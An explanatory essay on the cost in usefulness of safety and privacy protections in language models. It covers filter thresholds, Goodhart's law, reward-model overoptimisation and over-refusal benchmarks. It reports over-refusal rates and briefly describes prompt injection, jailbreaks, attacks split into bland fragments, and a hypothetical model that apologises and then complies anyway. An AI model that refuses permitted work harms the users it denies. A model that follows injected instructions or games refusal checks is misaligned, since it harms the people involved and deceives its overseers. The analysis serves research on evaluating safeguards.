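# What privacy and safety protections cost in usefulness: trade-offs and Goodhart effects in deployed language models

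## What do these protections guard against, and what counts as losing usefulness?

A large language model is a program that produces text fragment by fragment, using patterns learned from a very large body of writing. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google run these models as services that answer requests people type into an app or other firms send from their own software. A model may disclose data that should stay private, either from its training text or from what a user gave it (leakage). People can also use it to do harm, such as building a weapon or breaking into a computer system (misuse). A protection is any measure against leakage or misuse, whether in training, in the finished model or in the software around it.

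Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), in *Second Key Update*, an interim volume of the International AI Safety Report, state flatly that safety trades off against usefulness. In their example, a model that writes code well is valuable both to honest customers and to people who attack computers, so a developer who withholds the skill withholds it from both. It is less clear how far this example generalises, because "protection" covers many different mechanisms and "usefulness" means several things.

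### One request, from training data to logs

A nurse might ask a general-purpose assistant how much paracetamol in a day would damage an adult's liver. This is an ordinary question in nursing, but someone at risk of suicide could ask it in the same words.

The model can answer because its pretraining data, the text it learned from in the first and longest phase of training, included pharmacology. Developers can remove texts at this stage. Removing personal records guards against leakage, since a model cannot recite a record it was not trained on, and removing certain virology papers guards against misuse. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) rates such filtering as effective against some unwanted capabilities, but notes that filtering huge datasets is expensive, that filters make errors and can lower the dataset's quality, and that whether a passage is harmful depends on context.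 A toxicology table, for example, can be harmful in one context and harmless in another. Differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much any one training record can change a model's outputs, also acts during training and guards only against leakage.

Training sets a model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it responds. Unlearning alters a trained model so that it behaves as if it had not learned certain data or knowledge, and it can be used for privacy or safety. *Hallucination-Guided Unlearning* (2026) lists memorised private content, leaked copyrighted text and hazardous responses among the problems unlearning could reduce. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that suppressing hazardous abilities can make a model substantially safer, but that some good uses of the same abilities are lost.

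Refusal training makes a model decline certain kinds of request without removing the underlying knowledge. Developers show the model examples and reward the answers that human raters prefer. This mainly guards against misuse, but it can also protect privacy, for example by making a model decline requests for a private person's address.

Filters outside the model, usually classifiers, score the text that goes in and comes out. *Next generation constitutional classifiers* describes classifiers that Anthropic trained on artificial examples generated from written rules. The rules allow college chemistry homework but prohibit the synthesis of Schedule 1 chemicals, the class that the Chemical Weapons Convention controls most tightly. Anthropic reports that the first version cut the success rate of jailbreaks (prompts built to get round a model's safeguards) from 86% to 4.4%. Other filters guard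 against leakage by checking the output for patient names or card numbers. When a filter flags an exchange, the company can block it or send the request to a less capable model (known as fallback).

If the hospital has connected the assistant to patient records or the web, the request may also pass through tools, where both dangers can occur together. A web page can contain planted instructions, an attack known as prompt injection, and a model that followed them might send a patient's file to a stranger. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell and Carlsmith), which sets out how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, directs the model to treat instructions inside such material as information, not as commands. Sandboxing is a blunter protection that restricts what a model can access when it acts on its own, which rules out any task that needs the blocked access.

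The last protection is logging, which can reveal misuse that shows only across many requests. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of an attacker who sends hundreds of slight variants of one prompt, hoping one will work. Since June 2026, Anthropic has required prompts and answers for its most capable models to be stored for 30 days, including for business customers who previously had zero retention. Such logs guard against misuse by keeping data that a protection against leakage would delete.

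Monitoring can also start right after a model responds. In *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) had Claude models write a short safety assessment of each conversation at that point. Claude Fable 5's assessments flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier marked as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones.

Developers stack these measures because each of them sometimes fails. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes such a stack, from sandboxes during research to safeguards against misuse once a model is public. Each layer adds mistakes as well as protection. If three layers each wrongly stop 1% of harmless requests, and their errors are independent, together they stop about 3%. The nurse will seldom be able to tell which layer stopped her request.

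### The parts of usefulness

Utility is how much legitimate work the model does for its users. It has at least six parts: whether the user gets an answer, whether the answer is correct, whether it comes from the full model or a weaker one, how long it takes, what it costs, and which groups may use the model.

The nurse's question shows that these parts can fail separately. Askell and Carlsmith discuss nearly the same case, in which a user writes that she is a nurse and will sometimes ask about overdoses. The model cannot check the claim, so declining could be unhelpful and paternalistic, but answering could give dangerous information to someone at risk. They favor answering with care unless the business that deployed the model or the rest of the conversation gives a reason for doubt. They also reject the idea that an unhelpful response is automatically safe.

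If refusal training has made the model too cautious, it won't answer the nurse's question about paracetamol, but it will answer her questions about shift rotas as well, as quickly and as cheaply as before. If unlearning has instead removed too much of the model's knowledge of toxicology, it will answer the paracetamol question promptly and fluently but give the wrong figure. This is worse for her than a refusal, and anyone who only counts refusals will miss it.

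With a fallback filter, the nurse gets an answer, quite possibly a correct one, from a weaker model. Much tamer questions than hers can also trigger the fallback. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that during the week of Claude Fable 5's launch in June 2026, asking "What is protein?" switched a user to the older Claude Opus 4.8. The same question soon got a normal response. Filters also use extra computing power, which costs money, and the nurse has to wait if an output filter holds text back until it has scored it.

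A protection can keep people from using a model that otherwise works. Under Anthropic's retention rule, a hospital with a zero-retention arrangement had to turn on storage before its staff could use the covered models, but a nurse with a personal subscription noticed no change because Anthropic already stored consumer conversations. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports a different kind of restriction at OpenAI, which lets only approved security customers use GPT-6 Cyber.

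Some protections affect none of the six parts. The self-assessment monitor flags conversations for later review but blocks nothing (Business Today, *Anthropic explains how Claude flags conversations that may involve harmful activity*), so the nurse gets the same answer with or without it. She may lose some privacy, though, since Anthropic may keep a flagged conversation for investigation.

### Counting the mistakes

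Over-refusal means refusing a harmless request, or answering it only in part. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) has a neat example in "How to kill a python process", a routine question about stopping a computer program that happens to contain an alarming verb. Researchers agree on the idea more than on the count. *When LLM Defenses Backfire* (2026) includes partial refusals. *Dialectics of Alignment* (2026) computes

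$$ORR(M) = \frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x \in X} D(M(x)),$$

where $X$ is a set of harmless requests, $M(x)$ is the model's response to request $x$, and $D$ equals 1 if the opening of the response closely resembles a stock refusal phrase and 0 otherwise. An evasive half-answer with a friendly first sentence would probably score 0.

The false positive rate is the share of harmless requests that a protection blocks. It has the same denominator as the over-refusal rate and applies to filters as well as to the model's own refusals. The rate depends heavily on which harmless requests are tested. *When LLM Defenses Backfire* found more over-refusal on safe prompts chosen for their sensitive words than on ordinary user queries.

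The flag rate is the share of all traffic that a filter blocks, harmless and harmful together. If a fraction $h$ of requests is harmful, and the filter blocks a fraction $d$ of the harmful requests and a fraction $f$ of the harmless ones, then

$$\text{flag rate} = h\,d + (1-h)\,f.$$

If one request in a thousand is harmful, and a filter blocks 95% of harmful requests and 1% of harmless ones, then out of a million requests it blocks 950 harmful and 9,990 harmless ones, a flag rate of 1.09%. More than nine in ten of the blocked requests are harmless. A flawless filter would have the same flag rate if 1.09% of requests were harmful, so readers can infer little about a filter's errors from its published flag rate unless they also know the share of harmful requests.

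### Moving along the curve and shifting it

Most protections have a strictness setting, such as the score above which a filter blocks content. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) varies one such setting by pushing a model's internal activity along directions associated with refusal. As the push grew stronger, the model refused more harmful prompts, but also more harmless ones. The gap between the two refusal rates was widest at intermediate strengths and then closed, until the model was barely more likely to refuse a harmful prompt than a harmless one.

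The trade-off curve, or Pareto frontier, shows the best utility a method can reach at each level of protection. It comes from plotting protection against utility at every setting. A developer can move along the curve by changing the setting, or shift it by switching to a method that gives more protection and more utility. The table uses invented figures for two filters, A and B.

| Filter | Setting | Harmful requests blocked | Harmless requests blocked |
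|---|---|---|---|
| A | lenient | 70% | 1% |
| A | medium | 85% | 4% |
| A | strict | 95% | 12% |
| B | lenient | 85% | 0.5% |
| B | medium | 95% | 2% |
| B | strict | 99% | 6% |

Moving filter A from medium to strict raises protection by 10 percentage points, to 95%, but also raises the share of harmless requests lost by 8 points, to 12%. Switching to filter B at medium keeps protection at 95% and reduces that loss to 2%.

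A developer can also go from A at medium to B at strict. Users then see more harmless requests blocked than before, 6% against 4%, and may conclude that the new filter is worse, although it performs better than the old one at every level of protection that both can reach. The developer has used the improvement to increase protection. Understanding AI reports that Anthropic's newer filtering system catches bad prompts more reliably and at much lower running cost, but that Fable 5's filters were still almost certainly stricter than those of any other leading model. A similar choice may explain how both can be true.

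Changes to data storage, like changes to filters, can improve the trade-off between safety and usefulness. Many regulated companies found it hard to use models under the 30-day storage rule, and Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes the redesign that followed. The logs sit in the customer's cloud account under the customer's encryption keys, automated systems scan them for misuse, and flags go to the customer's staff. Abdullahi, in *Anthropic’s Claude Misuse Beta*, dates the public beta to 23 November 2026. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previews a comparable design, in which OpenAI's staff receive only a limited signal about the type of activity. If the scanning catches as much misuse as before, customers regain privacy and access without losing safety, though they pay their cloud provider for the storage.

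### Three questions that evidence can answer

The question "Does safety make models less useful?" is too vague to test. It can be split into three questions, which can have different answers for the same protection.

1. For a given method, does a stricter setting always mean less utility? A dose-response test answers this: vary the strictness of one protection on one model, and record protection and utility at each setting. A stretch where protection rises and utility stays flat would refute "always". Comparing models from different companies cannot settle the matter, because those models differ in much else besides strictness.

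2. Do better methods remove the loss? The fair comparison holds protection equal, as with A at strict and B at medium in the table. There the loss falls by five sixths and does not vanish, so "smaller" and "gone" need separate evidence.

3. Does some of the loss buy a better score and no protection? Developers steer by proxies, measurable stand-ins such as the refusal rate on a test set, and Goodhart's law warns that a proxy tends to part from what it stands for once people optimise it. A model that declined every message containing the word "overdose" would look better on a test made of crude overdose questions. The nurse would lose her answer, while a determined attacker could split the request into innocent-looking pieces and carry on. Kumari, in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*, reports that Anthropic itself argued in November 2026 that single-prompt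 tests and refusal rates may not reveal how models behave in real situations. Testing for this kind of loss takes a second measurement of protection, one that the developer did not train against, to see whether it rises along with the score.

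## Why might tightening a protection make a model less useful, and when is that Goodhart's law?

Even if developers could measure protection perfectly, most protections would still make a model less useful. A filter classifies requests by their wording and context, and harmless requests often resemble harmful ones in both. The filter blocks more harmless requests when the two kinds overlap more, and when the developer sets it to catch more of the harmful ones.

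### What overlap costs

Suppose a filter gives every request a suspicion score and blocks those above a threshold. The scores of harmless requests follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the scores of harmful requests follow one with mean 2 and the same standard deviation. To catch 95% of harmful requests, the developer must set the threshold 1.645 standard deviations below their mean, at 2 − 1.645 = 0.355. The filter then also blocks about 36% of harmless requests. To catch 99%, the developer must lower the threshold to −0.326, which is below the average harmless score, and the filter then blocks about 63% of harmless requests.

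For two such distributions with means a distance $\mu$ apart, the general formula is

$$\text{false positive rate} = \Phi(z_d - \mu),$$

where $d$ is the share of harmful requests caught, $\Phi(x)$ is the share of N(0,1) lying below $x$, and $z_d$ is the point at which $\Phi(z_d) = d$. A better classifier increases $\mu$. The table adds a filter that separates the two groups twice as well, with harmful scores at N(4,1).

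| Harmful scores | Harmful requests caught | Threshold | Harmless requests blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| N(2,1) | 95% | 0.355 | 36% |
| N(2,1) | 99% | −0.326 | 63% |
| N(4,1) | 95% | 2.355 | 0.9% |
| N(4,1) | 99% | 1.674 | 4.7% |

Doubling the distance between the two bell curves cuts the share of harmless requests blocked at 95% caught to about a fortieth, but catching the last few percent of harmful requests still blocks far more harmless ones per point than catching the earlier ones. At a threshold $t$, catching one more percentage point of harmful requests blocks another $e^{\mu^2/2 - \mu t}$ percentage points of harmless ones, which is the ratio of the curves' heights at $t$. With harmful scores at N(4,1), that is about 0.0003 points when the filter catches half the harmful requests, 0.24 points when it catches 95%, and 3.7 points when it catches 99%. Developers who tighten the same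 filter from different starting settings can therefore truthfully report anything from almost no loss of usefulness to a ruinous one.

These percentages also don't show how rare harmful requests are. Suppose the better filter screens a million requests, of which 100 are harmful. Raising the share of harmful requests it catches from 95% to 99% stops four more of them. It also raises the number of harmless requests blocked from about 9,300 to about 47,100, or roughly 9,500 more for each additional harmful request stopped. Whether that is acceptable depends on what the four requests would have led to. A developer might accept it if they concerned nerve agents, but would be unlikely to if they asked for insulting limericks. Real classifier scores do not follow neat bell curves, so developers have to measure a product's actual rates.

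### Noise and shared knowledge

Protections that act on the model itself reduce its usefulness in other ways. Private training adds random noise so that no single patient's record leaves a clear trace, but this noise can also hide a pattern that only a few hundred patients share.

Unlearning can make a model less useful because wanted and unwanted knowledge are often the same knowledge. A nurse and a poisoner could both use the dose at which paracetamol damages the liver. The overlap can also be less direct. Nerve agents and some Alzheimer's drugs both inhibit the enzyme acetylcholinesterase, so a model that has lost the biochemistry of nerve agents will explain the drugs badly. A better filter might use context to tell the nurse from the poisoner, but deleting a fact from the model removes it for both. Where knowledge overlaps like this, even better unlearning methods probably can't avoid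 some loss of usefulness.

In these cases, the developer trades some usefulness for some protection. Goodhart's law instead concerns the link between a measure and what it is supposed to measure.

### Goodhart's law and its four variants

Goodhart's law comes from monetary policy. Goodhart (1984), in *Problems of Monetary Management*, reprinted a 1975 paper on the troubles that followed when the British authorities adopted a new approach to controlling money in 1971. According to *Goodhart's law* (2018), an unsigned account written in Goodhart's voice, central banks wanted to control inflation by targeting some measure of the money supply, and each country tended to pick the measure with the steadiest past relationship to national income. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down, and the breakdown seemed worst for the measures that the banks had chosen as targets. Goodhart commented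 that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". He calls this "a throwaway line in a speech" in an interview quoted in Radix UK's *Big data*.

The best-known version, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes from *'Improving ratings'* (1997), an essay by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern on the auditing of British universities. Neither version refers to how much is given up to pursue the target, and a measure can stay good or become worthless whether that is a lot or a little.

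*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) defines a Goodhart effect as optimisation causing the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy to collapse. It distinguishes four ways this can happen, which often occur together.

Regressional Goodhart is the mildest variant. It occurs when a proxy $M$ equals the goal $G$ plus noise, so selecting for a high $M$ also selects for lucky noise. Suppose a developer trains 20 versions of a model, each of which would refuse 90% of harmful requests, and tests each on 200 harmful prompts. Chance alone moves a score by about 2 percentage points, and the best of the 20 will typically score about 94%. If that version also refuses more harmless requests than the others, choosing it gives users a less useful model that is no safer. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this variant unavoidable with any inexact measure. The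 central banks may have run into it too, since a measure chosen for having the steadiest record is likely to owe part of that record to luck.

In extremal Goodhart, optimisation pushes the proxy into a range where its relationship to the goal no longer holds. Refusal rates on harmful prompts are a reasonable guide to a model's judgement as long as the models being compared also answer ordinary questions. A model that refuses everything scores 100% but has no judgement, so the score no longer measures judgement. It still measures protection, because nobody could misuse such a model.

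Causal Goodhart arises when someone intervenes on the proxy, or on something that links it to the goal, in a way that doesn't advance the goal. Manheim and Garrabrant's simplest example is a teacher who changes pupils' grades, which doesn't change what they have learned. Something similar could happen with the refusal detector in *Dialectics of Alignment*, which checks only the opening of a response. If a developer applied it to harmful prompts instead of harmless ones and trained against the result, the model could learn to apologise first and then give the instructions anyway, raising its refusal score without removing the harmful content.

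Adversarial Goodhart requires a second party with different aims. For example, a filter that blocks only verbatim copies of memorised text can score perfectly on a test of exact copies, but a person who wants the text may get around the filter by asking for a slightly altered version. The second party may also be someone the measure was meant to motivate. Manheim and Garrabrant give the (possibly legendary) example of a bounty on dead cobras in colonial India, which led people to breed cobras. Similarly, if a regulator set a pass mark on a public list of harmful prompts, a developer could meet it by training on the list.

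### The measured curve

Evidence for Goodhart effects in machine learning was mostly anecdotal for a long time. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured one systematically, using the GPT-3 family of models. Developers commonly train a reward model to predict which of two answers a person would prefer, then optimise the language model to score well on it. The reward model is therefore a proxy for human judgement. Checking it against real people at every step would have been too expensive, so Gao and colleagues used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. They used its labels on pairs of answers to train smaller proxy reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters.

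They then optimised against each proxy in one of two ways. In best-of-$n$ sampling, the language model writes $n$ answers and the proxy picks its favourite. In reinforcement learning, training changes the language model itself so that it produces answers the proxy scores highly. To track how far optimisation had gone, they used $d$, the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far the new distribution of answers has moved from the original one. The gold score $R$ followed

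$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d).$$

Here $\alpha$ sets how fast quality improves at first, and $\beta$ sets how quickly the improvement wears off. Both values differ between the two methods. In best-of-$n$ sampling, both change with the size of the proxy, but in reinforcement learning only $\beta$ changes noticeably.

In both formulas, quality rises to a peak and then falls. For best-of-$n$, the peak is at $d = \alpha/2\beta$, and at twice that distance quality is back where it started. For reinforcement learning, the peak is at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$, and the whole gain is gone at about 2.7 times that distance. The proxy score keeps rising past the peak, so a developer who watched only that score would think the model was still improving. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula using data up to $n$ = 1,000,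 and it then correctly predicted results up to $n$ = 60,000. They are less sure of the reinforcement learning formula near $d = 0$, where its slope becomes infinite.

They also connect the curve to the four variants. If the proxy equalled the gold score $X$ plus independent, normally distributed noise $Z$, the share of each point of proxy gain that was real would be

$$\frac{\operatorname{Var}(X)}{\operatorname{Var}(X)+\operatorname{Var}(Z)}.$$

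If a proxy score contained as much noise as signal, half of every gain in it would be real. That share can be small but never negative, so this simple kind of regressional Goodhart cannot explain why quality eventually falls. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mostly to extremal Goodhart, in which optimisation produces answers unlike those in the proxy's training data, where its scores are unreliable. For example, a proxy may learn to score long answers higher and continue to do so after extra length has stopped helping. Quality held up better with larger proxies and with proxies trained on more data. Gao and colleagues did not expect to see adversarial Goodhart, because they thought their models were too weak to manipulate a proxy deliberately, and they warn against extrapolating their results to models that could.

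In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found the same pattern in methods such as direct preference optimisation, which train on human preferences without a separate reward model as the proxy. On a summarisation task judged by GPT-4, quality again rose and then fell as models moved away from their starting point. Models allowed to move furthest often did best after only a quarter of one pass through the data. The smallest model, with 1 billion parameters, deteriorated almost at once, while the largest, with 6.9 billion, showed little or no decline under one of the three methods. Gao's reinforcement learning formula fitted these results well, but so did a simple quadratic in $d$, so the evidence for the rise and fall is stronger than the evidence for the exact equation.

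How far can a developer safely push? Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, relate the answer to the amount of preference data. In their model, the achievable gain grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\ K\}},$$

where $M$ is the number of human comparisons behind the proxy and $K$ is the KL divergence that the developer allows. Once $K$ exceeds about $\log M$, the comparisons contain no more information to exploit, and further optimisation risks doing harm. Logarithms grow slowly. If the ceiling were exactly proportional to $\sqrt{\log M}$, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 would raise it by only about 40%. Experiments with a gold model of 70 billion parameters fitted this form closely, although the fits separate $\sqrt{\log M}$ only weakly from plain $\log M$.

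*Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) summarises results in which the effect of over-optimising a proxy depends on how often the proxy makes extreme errors, compared with how often the goal itself takes extreme values. If extreme errors are rarer than extreme goal values, further optimisation keeps helping. As the errors become more common, further optimisation first becomes useless and then harmful.

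These experiments measured the general quality of answers, as judged by another model, and not attacks or refusals. They therefore don't show where the peak lies for safety training, or whether a particular company has passed it. They do show that a score can rise while the quality it is meant to measure falls, and that more data or a better proxy moves the peak further out.

### A test that tells them apart

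The threshold example is an ordinary trade-off, even if a bad one, rather than a case of Goodhart's law. When the filter goes from catching 95% of harmful requests to 99%, it stops four more of them. The 38,000 blocked users lose a great deal, but the higher score still reflects an increase in protection.

The example becomes a Goodhart effect if attackers learn to break each harmful request into pieces so bland that their scores follow N(−1,1), lower than those of typical harmless requests, while the developer's test set still consists of crude prompts whose scores follow N(4,1). Moving the threshold from 2.355 to 1.674 still raises the share of test prompts caught from 95% to 99% and blocks the same 38,000 additional harmless requests, but the share of real attacks caught rises only from 0.04% to about 0.4%.

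The developer's own test and a count of blocked users look identical in the two versions. To tell them apart, the developer needs a measure of protection that played no part in the tuning. If $\Delta P$ is the gain in the score and $\Delta S$ is the gain on the independent measure, both in percentage points of harmful requests stopped, then

$$r = \frac{\Delta S}{\Delta P}$$

is the share of the gain that is real. In the original example $r$ is 1, and with the disguised attacks it is about 0.08. If usefulness falls and $r$ is close to 1, the loss is a trade-off. If usefulness falls and $r$ is close to 0, it is a Goodhart effect. A negative $r$ would put the developer on the far side of Gao's peak. Lowering a threshold cannot do this, since it never unblocks anything, but retraining a model can. Values in between are common, because some of any selected gain is luck.

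To compare two protections, researchers should tune each until it gains the same amount on the same test, say four points, and then see which gains more on the independent measure. Otherwise, one method can look better only because it was tuned harder to raise the score.

The test is only as reliable as its independent measure. New prompts are not enough if the same flawed detector scores them, because if a model has learned to apologise before complying, the detector will make the same mistake on the new prompts. The measure should include people or programs that adapt their attacks to the protection, and it needs many prompts. With 200 prompts and a catch rate of 95%, the standard error is about 1.5 points, which is too large to confirm a one-point gain.

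A refusal rate can be a poor measure of safety on its own. *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?* (2026) tested language models alone and inside software that lets them act as research agents, recording both explicit refusals and attack success, the share of attempts that obtained harmful help. Under an automated attack, putting GPT-5.5 inside either of two chemistry agents cut refusals from 80% to 8% or less, and attack success rose from 2% to 60%. But when GPT-6-Luna received plain harmful requests, putting it inside a drug-discovery agent cut average refusals from 46% to 8.7% without raising attack success, which went from 2.7% to 1.3%. Training that agent to refuse 46% of the time again would raise its refusal rate by about 37 points but could lower attack success on those requests by at most 1.3 points, so $r$ could not exceed about 0.04.

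Comparisons between models are weaker evidence. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) audited 21 models and found almost no correlation between how often a model refuses harmless requests and how often it complies with harmful ones (r = −0.032). One of them, Airavata, refused 40.7% of the harmless requests and still complied with 11.7% of the harmful ones. The lack of correlation doesn't show that stricter refusal gives no protection, because models also differ in how well they separate harmful requests from harmless ones. In the table, the better filter set to catch 99% of harmful requests still blocks fewer harmless ones than the worse filter set to catch 95%. A set of models that differ in this way can show no correlation even if every one of them would become less useful if made stricter. Airavata's results might reflect a bad trade-off or a Goodhart effect, and only tests of that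 model at several settings could distinguish the two.

### Is every trade-off a Goodhart effect?

One could object that this distinction is stricter than ordinary usage, since people often say "Goodhart" when a company tries to improve one number and something else gets worse. Manheim and Garrabrant note that wide use has perhaps made the term ambiguous, and they admit that their categories do not match what Goodhart originally discussed.

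A better version of the objection does not depend on usage. A developer wants a model that is both safe and useful. A refusal score is a proxy that covers only safety, so pushing it far enough makes the model worse overall, and the score no longer tracks the developer's real goal. Gao and colleagues describe something similar when they discuss proxies that omit important features. On this view, the 38,000 blocked requests are a Goodhart effect after all.

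I think (as one might put it from the developer's side) the reply is to ask which goal the proxy is standing in for.

The objection is correct if the goal is the model's overall value, but then every loss of usefulness from a protection counts as a Goodhart effect, and the label no longer helps anyone decide what to do. If the goal is protection, Goodhart effects and trade-offs call for different remedies. Blanket refusal, for example, is a Goodhart effect if the score is meant to measure good judgement, but a very bad trade-off if it is meant to measure only protection.

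A developer facing a trade-off has to decide whether the protection is worth the lost usefulness, or find a method that loses less usefulness for the same protection. In the original threshold example, moving back from 99% to 95% restores 38,000 harmless requests per million but lets four more harmful ones through. With the disguised attacks, the same move restores just as many harmless requests and lets through only about one more harmful request in every three million, so the developer in that case should loosen the filter and replace the test.

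## How is the loss of usefulness measured?

The examples so far assumed that a developer knows what share of harmless requests a filter blocks. To find out, someone has to collect harmless requests, send them to the protected model and decide which responses count as refusals. How each step is done can change the result by more than the protection does.

### Harmless prompts that sound dangerous

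Models refuse so few everyday requests that a random sample shows little about over-refusal. Researchers therefore write harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) has 250 handwritten ones, 25 for each of ten kinds of resemblance. Some contain a word with two meanings ("Where can I buy a can of coke?"). Others put a violent act in a safe setting, such as building a weapon in Minecraft, or ask for a fictional person's private details. A model that answered everything would score perfectly on these prompts, so *XSTest* also has 200 unsafe ones that differ from the safe ones as little as possible, for example by changing "kill a Python process" to "kill a person".

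Röttger and colleagues sorted the responses by hand into full compliance, full refusal and partial refusal, which includes responses that refuse and then answer anyway. Meta's Llama 2, with its original system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before the user's message), fully refused 38% of the safe prompts and partially refused another 21.6%. GPT-4 fully refused 6.4% and partially refused 2%. They counted any direct attempt at an answer as compliance, however inaccurate, so XSTest cannot detect whether a model has lost knowledge.

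XSTest no longer separates leading models well, and its results alone would suggest that over-refusal is nearly solved. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, ran six models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google on several public test sets in August 2026. The models refused between 0.4% and 2.8% of XSTest's safe prompts, but between 15.2% and 45.2% of the prompts in FalseReject, a newer set of harmless prompts.

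Cui, Chiang and colleagues (2024) used language models to write a much larger set of prompts for *OR-Bench*. A model with few safety restrictions wrote 2,000 harmful requests in each of ten categories, then rewrote each one as five prompts meant to be harmless. Three other models voted on whether each rewrite was safe, and about 80,000 passed. When checked against expert labels, the voting models let through 16% of harmful prompts. Cui and colleagues estimate that if 10% of the rewrites were harmful before the vote, about 1.8% of those that passed would be harmful. They put the actual share before the vote below 10%.

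Even so, 1.8% of 80,000 is 1,440 prompts, which is more than OR-Bench's entire "hard" subset. Cui and colleagues chose that subset's roughly 1,000 prompts because at least three leading models had refused them. Selecting for refusals probably also selects for harmful prompts that the vote failed to remove, so some of the over-refusal on the hard subset may be correct refusal. The selection certainly raises the refusal rates. Claude 2.1 refused 73% of the full set and 99.8% of the hard subset, and neither figure estimates how often it refused its users' requests.

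### Capability tests with the protection on and off

Researchers can check whether a protection has damaged a model's knowledge or reasoning by giving the model the same exam with the protection on and off. Using the same questions makes small losses easier to detect. Suppose that on 1,000 questions the protection turns 20 right answers wrong and 8 wrong answers right. The net loss is 1.2 percentage points, with a standard error of about 0.5. If the two versions had answered different sets of 1,000 questions and got around 80% right, the standard error would be about 1.8 points, which is larger than the loss.

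These tests have the opposite weakness to XSTest. A question about fractions does not sound dangerous, so a model that is far too cautious will still answer it. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) altered the refusals that models learn from during safety training, aiming to reduce false refusals, and scores on six standard benchmarks barely changed. The paper reasonably presents this as evidence that the change did not harm general ability, but the result also means that those six benchmarks would be a poor way to look for over-refusal.

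### Traffic, delay and what users do

A developer can avoid artificial prompts by replaying recorded traffic through a new filter without blocking anyone. This gives the flag rate for the real mix of requests. People can then read a sample of the flagged requests to estimate what share were harmless. If harmful requests are rare in the traffic, the false positive rate is roughly the flag rate multiplied by that share. For example, if 1% of traffic is flagged and 90% of the sample is harmless, the false positive rate is about 0.9%. The sample excludes harmful requests that the filter missed, so it cannot measure protection.

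Live traffic is harder to interpret because users react to the filter. If someone sends a blocked request three times, the count of blocks rises by three. The flag rate can also fall because the worst-affected users have given up and cancelled their subscriptions.

Counting blocked requests also misses the computing power and delay that a protection adds. SmoothLLM, one of the defences that Cui and colleagues tested, makes altered copies of each input and combines the results. It only slightly raised refusals of both toxic and harmless prompts, but running ten copies would take about ten times the computing power. Average delay can hide a few very slow requests. If a filter adds 0.05 seconds to 99% of requests and six seconds to the rest, the average added delay is only 0.11 seconds.

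Complaints and surveys can show which refusals bother people, but they overrepresent people who care enough to complain or respond. A randomised trial would be better evidence. The developer would give some users a stricter setting and compare how much work each group finished. This comparison would include the effects of users rephrasing requests, retrying and giving up.

Retrying probably recovers only some of the lost work. Jordan resent each refused prompt four times, excluding those from the harmful sets. The share that then got a mix of answers and refusals ranged from 1.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 15.0% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. These figures are rough because other defensible ways of handling disputed labels put Sol's share between 1.1% and 29.1%.

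### The denominator decides the headline

Suppose 100,000 people send an assistant a million requests in a day, in 250,000 sessions. All the requests are harmless, but a filter blocks 10,000 of them. These include 6,000 of the 12,000 requests sent by 1,200 users who work in hospital poisons units. Other users, including students and worried parents, also ask about poisons.

| What is counted | Total | With at least one block | Rate |
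|---|---|---|---|
| Requests | 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 1.0% |
| Sessions | 250,000 | 6,500 | 2.6% |
| Users | 100,000 | 4,800 | 4.8% |
| Requests about poisons | 20,000 | 8,000 | 40% |
| Requests from poisons units | 12,000 | 6,000 | 50% |

Every rate in the table is correct, so the company can truthfully say that its filter affects 1% of requests, even though it has made half of the poisons units' requests useless. The rate per request can also fall without any change for those units. If a million extra homework questions arrive the next day and the filter blocks none of them, the rate falls to 0.5%.

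Real refusal rates vary this much between subjects. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on protein-design requests in sets of three, which applied the same task to an ordinary human protein, a protein from a dangerous pathogen, and a toxin or a protein from an organism under the tightest controls. For ordinary human proteins, the four Anthropic models refused 43.8% of requests overall. They refused 10.1% of requests to predict a protein's structure and 100% of requests to make one more stable, although the stability figure comes from only three prompts. The combined refusal rate for 18 of the 19 models was 20.0%, but every model refused either at most 6% or at least 32%.

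Weidener and colleagues also point out that in an automated research pipeline, a refusal at any step stops the whole run. If a run has five harmless steps and the model has an independent 10% chance of refusing each one, about 41% of runs fail.

### Which comparison supports which claim

Dose-response tests give the clearest evidence of cause, and researchers have already run small ones. Röttger and colleagues found that removing Llama 2's system prompt cut full refusals of safe prompts from 38% to 14%, while adding a protective prompt to a Mistral model raised them from 0.8% to 9.6%.

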